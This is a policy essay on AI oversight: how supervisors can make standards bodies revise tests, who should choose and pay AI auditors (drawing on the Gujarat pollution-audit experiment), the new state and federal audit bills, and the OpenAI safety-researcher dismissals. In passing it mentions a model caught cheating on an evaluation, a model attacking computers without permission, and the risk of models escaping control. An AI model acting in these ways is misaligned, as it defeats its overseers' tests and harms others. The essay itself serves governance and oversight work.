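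The supervisor's threat to impose a fallback has to be believable. If it had to justify each fallback as thoroughly as OSHA must justify a chemical limit, it would rarely finish one in time. The supervisor would also need people who could design an AI test. Thomas would build it around part of CAISI, which has some of that expertise but would need more staff and a more stable position than it has had this year. Until then, the fallback could be something simple, such as a higher pass mark on the existing test or another organisation's test that is already in use.

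The larger weakness is that the plan depends on the supervisor issuing an order. In 2011 FERC could already issue an order and set a deadline, the first two parts of Thomas's plan, but it did neither, so there was no order for a fallback rule to strengthen.

A statute could fix this by removing some of the supervisor's choice. Whenever an official investigation recommended a new rule, the supervisor would have 60 days to order one or publish its reasons for refusing, and a court could review the refusal. FERC would have had until October 2011 to respond to the winter recommendations made that August. It might still have refused, but it would have had to explain why a voluntary guideline was enough. For AI, the same duty could arise when the best models scored above 90% on a test, or when a serious incident involved behaviour that no test measured. Some of these triggers would be false alarms,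 but publishing a refusal takes much less work than writing a new standard.

Hoefer proposes that any mandatory AI body expire after five years unless Congress votes to keep it. This would force lawmakers to look at the body's record, but it would also give opponents an easy way to end it, since a minority in the Senate could block the renewal. A review every five years with no automatic expiry would be safer, and FERC already reviews NERC that often.

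Thomas suggests a way to begin without a new statute. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve the resulting tests, and federal agencies would buy only models that passed them. This could give SAFA a supervisor fairly soon. But a developer could still leave if it was willing to lose federal contracts, and a later administration could drop the arrangement as easily as this one created it.

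### California's proposal for state standards

California may establish a supervisor for developers before the federal government does. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies met the deadline, and Newsom released their recommendations two days later.

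The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes licensed independent verification organisations that would turn these standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their uncensored findings. The state could also order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect in the meantime.

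This division of labour makes the tests easier to revise. The state could require, for example, that a model must not give an untrained person meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The verification organisations could then change their test questions every few months without waiting for new regulations. The arrangement would also keep the most coercive decision, the shutdown order, with public officials.

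The proposal is less convincing on how the baseline would change. After each shutdown order, the state's emergency services office would have to investigate and update its safety guidance. The grid lacked an automatic trigger like this. But the requirement would apply only after a shutdown, which would ideally be rare, and it would cover the guidance but not the binding standards. The legislature could extend it to any serious incident and require the state to reconsider the standards as well.

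One verification organisation could also write an easier test than another, which would give developers a reason to choose that organisation. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would need to compare tests regularly to know when to do so, perhaps by running several organisations' tests on the same model.

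According to the same article, the state standards would refer to national and international ones, so California could end up using SAFA's tests. If the state named a particular edition, it would face the problem OSHA had with ACGIH's lists. A better rule would specify the result a test must achieve and let the state approve new editions as they appear.

None of this is law yet. The California legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers. A weaker federal law could override the state's standards. But many of the largest American developers are based in California, so a state law could change what most of them do.

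### When the supervisor is captured, political or slow

Developers could win over a supervisor as well as a standards body. Thomas, who would put the supervisor in the Commerce Department, says that the department leans towards industry. The power to write a rule usually includes the power to delete one, so a captured supervisor could weaken a test that the body's experts wanted to keep. Congress could limit this by making tests harder to loosen than to tighten. For instance, it could let the supervisor impose a stricter test after the normal notice and comment, but require the agreement of the body's independent governors to weaken one.

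A rule that always favoured tightening would also be dangerous, because an administration could use a strict test against a company it disliked. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June makes this plausible. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the statute, require the supervisor to take public comment and give reasons, and let courts settle disputes. Congress should also make each test apply equally to every frontier developer. This would make it harder to disguise a rule aimed at one company, though a test could still happen to target one company's weak point. Amodei's proposed statutory regulator would need the same protections.

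Politics can also change what a supervisor is willing to do. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut down dangerous models. In 2026, after several alarming incidents, he asked his agencies how to require both. He may well be right to change his mind, but a standards body can't plan for such changes. Fixed triggers would help because they would also apply in years without such incidents.

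The supervisor's delays are easier to limit. If it missed its deadline for reviewing a test, the test could take effect automatically. The SEC has worked under such a limit for FINRA's rules since 2010. Treating silence as approval carries some legal risk because courts want the government to exercise real control, but the supervisor could still change the test afterwards.

Even with these protections, a supervisor could make bad decisions. Having no supervisor is a more basic problem, because nobody then has the authority to overrule a standards body's members if they prefer an outdated test. FERC's delay was a serious failure, but NERC had to respond once FERC began giving orders.

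## What changes when someone else chooses and pays the auditor

A government supervisor can order a better safety test, but it still needs an honest report of how each model performed. Under Google's FARO plan, a developer would hire its own auditor, and companies that signed the White House accord are hiring theirs before its 31 December deadline. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from factories in western India.

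### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, after a court order, the state of Gujarat began requiring an environmental audit every year from factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired a private auditor approved by the state regulator. The auditor had to visit three times, sample the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the regulator. The plant could hire someone else the next year, and it negotiated the fee, which was often too low to pay for proper measurements.

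In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to test a different system. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants and randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeat ones. The remaining plants continued to hire their own auditors.

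Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors adjusted or invented their numbers. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using more honest auditors.

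The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, which is modest compared with how widely plants differed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and usually did so only for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Even the effect of the accuracy payments, which came a year later, can't be isolated, because they started for all the auditors at once, after the auditors had a year to learn that someone would repeat their measurements. But the central fund probably would not have been enough by itself, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no repeat checks could save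 money by skipping the plant visit.

More frequent inspection was a weaker remedy. The same four economists reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that when Gujarat's regulator more than doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants, inspectors cited more violations, but average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

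These lessons are harder to apply to AI in one respect, because many of an auditor's conclusions, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate, are judgments on which two honest experts might disagree. A pollution reading, by contrast, has a right answer that a second person can check. A second evaluator can also rerun an AI test, if the developer has kept the exact version of the model.

### Credit ratings and hospital inspections

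Bond ratings also changed when the payer changed. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or that came from weaker borrowers, so a general change in its methods is a less likely explanation.

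The same payment system contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank could take a package of mortgages to another rating agency if the first didn't give it a top rating. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of that year's top-rated securities were later downgraded.

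Payment was only part of the problem, because the agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. An agency paid by investors would have made many of the same mistakes using the same models. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which someone other than the issuer would assign the rating agency for such securities. The SEC did the study but never created such a system.

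The evidence from hospitals is less clear. American hospitals must meet federal safety requirements to receive money from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. A hospital can pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to check that it meets them, or a state agency can inspect it instead. Miranda Lam and colleagues' *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (*BMJ*, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that states inspected. The study covered about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over.

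| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, but patients rated them slightly lower. The difference in medical deaths did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did about as well as those that used other private accreditors.

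These results give no sign that patients do worse when hospitals pay their own inspectors. But the state-inspected hospitals were more often small and rural, and statistical adjustments may not have fully removed the effects of that difference. The study also measured patients' health rather than inspectors' honesty, so both kinds of inspector could have been equally truthful, or equally bad at finding the problems that kill people. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence about who should choose and pay an auditor, because it assigned the audit system at random and checked the auditors' answers.

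### What the new AI laws and bills require

California has created an official status for outside AI reviewers but does not yet require anyone to use them. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028.

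In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER AI Act the same month. Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

| Law or bill | Who designates the reviewer | Who pays | Is review compulsory? | Who sets and updates the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Presumably the client | No | Reviewers document their own methods, which the agency assesses |
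| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the same agency by 2029 | Presumably the client | No, but auditors must register | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | No agency; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Presumably the developer | Yes, every year from 2028 | Unclear |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Commerce Department | Presumably the developer | Yes, every six months | CAISI would develop frameworks and standards |
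| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department | Unclear | Yes, regularly | Unclear |

None of these measures appears to stop a developer from choosing its reviewer or to create a common fund. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both California laws, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois requires financial independence, which probably rules out shares and other business ties but still allows the developer to pay the audit fee.

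Licensing helps if the state is willing to withdraw a licence. Auditors in Gujarat needed official approval, but most of the violations still went unreported, which suggests that licensing alone isn't enough. A licensing agency also has to find out which reviewers are careless, which will be hard if it only reads their reports.

Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against standards set by the state. Kalkar and colleagues report that a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives companies a reason to volunteer. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. Few other provisions anywhere hold the tester responsible for an outdated test.

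An earlier federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection might encourage more organisations to enter the field, but it would weaken the kind of threat that made ASME more careful about its boiler code.

Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If an evaluator found serious faults that fell short of these limits, the department would have no power under the bill to stop the release. The bill would also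 override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could weaken Illinois' audits before they begin.

The federal measures may not become law in their current form. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Their bill's six-month review cycle would also leave gaps. Leading laboratories release a model about every two months on average, as Kalkar and colleagues note, so a developer could release three models between reviews.

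### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have let outsiders test their models for years, but largely on the developers' terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* describes these tests as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. That is useful, but it lets the company decide which claims outsiders start from.

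In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company can read internal messages, watch a model in training and ask staff what worries them. This could reveal dangers that a test just before release would miss.

Anthropic began with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic has also discussed pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

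METR can afford to do this because it has donors. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. But CNBC reported that METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donations also don't give it a right to enter a laboratory, so a developer that disliked its findings could choose not to invite it back.

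The companies and their evaluators also need to agree on who decides what the public learns. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article, notes that Amodei has called for evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. Disputes about security could still arise, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. The article suggests that an independent security expert decide what to withhold, and that the evaluator's conclusion and the reasons for any cuts remain public. This would be much better than giving the developer the final say.

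### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI has shown how much an outside evaluator depends on a company's own staff. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

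Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. In a post quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied doing. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues.

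OpenAI, by contrast, said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

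The public statements don't show which account is right. OpenAI generally keeps personnel matters private, which is normal but prevents outsiders from checking its claim. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee could break a confidentiality rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the effect the researchers describe could still occur, because employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A central fund to pay evaluators would not solve this problem, because the developer would still employ the people with the information. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a rule on what staff may share, letting the evaluator interview them in private, and having someone outside the company review any dismissal connected to those conversations. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers,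 but an employee answering an evaluator's routine questions may not think of that as whistleblowing.

### A common fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for changing who pays. They would have Congress or a state require AI companies to pay into a common fund. A designation body would decide which IVOs were qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign them to companies and pay them. Companies and IVOs would have no role in governing the administrator. A public authority would approve its budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

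An evaluation under this plan would start with written proposals from interested IVOs, each explaining what it wanted to test, how, and what access it needed. A committee would first reject technically inadequate proposals and only then compare prices. If several good candidates remained, it could choose between them competitively or take them in turn. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it could not pick a friendlier one.

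The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work. The fee would not increase for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, responding to incidents and retesting models after repairs. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that spending.

This follows the Gujarat experiment fairly closely but relies less on chance and more on expert selection. Expert selection makes sense when one evaluator understands biological weapons and another understands hacking, but it also makes the committee powerful. With only a few frontier developers and a few good evaluators, committee members would know everyone involved, and an IVO with a reputation for being "difficult" could lose work even if no company had a vote.

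The small number of evaluations also makes repeat checks more important. Suppose five developers each undergo two evaluations a year, and three of the ten reports are misleading. If the administrator repeats two evaluations chosen at random, it has a 53% chance of including at least one that produced a misleading report. If it repeats five, the chance rises to 92%. At $5 million each, the ten original evaluations and five repeats would cost $75 million a year, less than INPO spent on inspecting nuclear plants in 2010.

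Finding enough qualified evaluators may be harder than finding the money. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their contractors. Even if a fund assigned evaluators at random, they could share the developers' assumptions. The plan would therefore spend some of the money on training and on grants for new organisations. Several of its supporters work for evaluation groups that might benefit from these grants, so the budget deserves a close look, but this is not a reason to dismiss the idea.

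The plan relies partly on the PCAOB as a precedent, but that board's compulsory fees pay for overseeing auditors, and companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug regulation is a closer example of pooled payment, since manufacturers' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews and no manufacturer chooses its reviewer. But Congress must renew those fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. Companies can influence a reviewer they don't hire if it needs their cooperation to get its next budget.

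A purely voluntary fund would be even weaker. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's content moderation decisions, and Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust. Meta can't take back money it has already given, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. SAFA's members could improve on this by committing several years of contributions in advance.

### An auditor of auditors

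Brundage and colleagues concentrate on who would check the auditors. They propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards for AI audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over the body's standards. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

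Their plan would use four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit can prove. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice in AI, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and looks more broadly at the company. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet possible, so a clean audit today leaves considerable room for a company to hide something.

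If an audit covered only management systems, as Responsible Care's certification did, the auditor would have to say so. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company's safety claims and evaluate its practices against regulations and the industry's best methods.

An auditor of auditors would also need deadlines for revising its own standards, which the PCAOB lacked.

### When an honest auditor uses an outdated test

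An honest auditor can still apply a test that measures the wrong thing. Gujarat's auditors measured the total particulate matter leaving a chimney. The smallest particles do much of the damage to people's lungs, but a plant could meet the limit for the total while still releasing many of them. Better pay and repeat measurements would make the reported total more accurate but wouldn't reveal the particles' sizes.

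The Joint Commission's rules on pain show how inspectors can help spread a bad standard. From 2001, the commission expected hospitals to assess pain in all patients, at a time when many doctors believed opioid painkillers carried little risk of addiction. Critics later argued that the rules encouraged overprescribing. The commission disputed this, and the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of drug marketing and other pressures on doctors. But if the critics were right, a more conscientious inspector would have done more harm. The commission dropped the requirement to assess every patient in 2009, and a broader revision took effect in 2018.

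AI auditors could easily face the same problem. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an evaluator might have run a standard hacking test correctly, reported the score truthfully and said nothing about whether the model attacked computers without permission. Assigning evaluators at random would not have changed the result, because they would all have used the same test.

Evaluators are also among the first people to notice when a test has stopped working. They see which questions every model answers correctly, which ones seem to have leaked, and what models do that the scoring ignores. METR was trying to measure something else when it noticed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. If a contract pays only for a pass-or-fail result, the evaluator has little reason to record these observations.

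Kalkar and colleagues would give standards bodies anonymous summaries of recurring failures and of how well the evaluators' methods worked. They also want IVOs to revise or retire methods that miss important behaviour. They leave open how often IVOs should do this and how the designation body would know that an IVO had fallen behind. Under this system, a standards body could receive excellent summaries for years without acting on them.

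### Making audit findings lead to revision

A law could close this gap by imposing duties on both the auditor and the standards body. Every audit report would include a section on faults in the test and worrying behaviour the test didn't measure. The auditor would send this section to the standards body and the government supervisor at the same time, so that the standards body could not quietly ignore it. Security experts could keep dangerous details out of the public version.

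The standards body would then have, say, 30 days to fix the test, set a date for a revision or publish its reasons for refusing. Technical staff could correct small faults, and the board would decide whether to test for a new danger. If the supervisor disagreed with a refusal, it could order a revision with a deadline and a fallback rule, as Thomas suggests.

The auditor's contract would need to pay for work outside the approved proposal. Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, payment depends partly on whether the IVO followed its proposal and documented and justified any changes. That protects against an evaluator who changes the test halfway through to get a particular result, but it could also discourage evaluators from investigating anything unexpected. The fund could set aside a fixed share of each evaluation, perhaps a fifth of the working hours, for such investigation. The report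 would keep these findings separate from the planned results, as the plan already requires.

Auditors would have a financial reason to recommend new tests, since longer and more complicated tests mean more paid work. The fund could therefore pay a second evaluator to check a finding before it could force the board to act, and that evaluator would agree not to bid for any resulting work. This check would add a few weeks, so the supervisor should be able to skip it when the danger is urgent.

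The strongest step would be to cancel certificates already issued once a fault in the test is confirmed, much as Brundage and colleagues would let audit findings lapse. If two evaluators found that a hacking test did not account for unauthorised attacks, every certificate based on it could expire after 90 days unless the developer passed a revised version. Developers would then have a reason to help finish the revised test quickly, if customers or the law required a certificate.

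An expiry date of this kind could also be unfair, because a developer with a safe model might lose its certificate if the standards body was slow. The supervisor could extend the certificate for a short time, but it should have to publish the extension and the reason for it. Otherwise the easiest response to every faulty test would be to extend the old certificates again.
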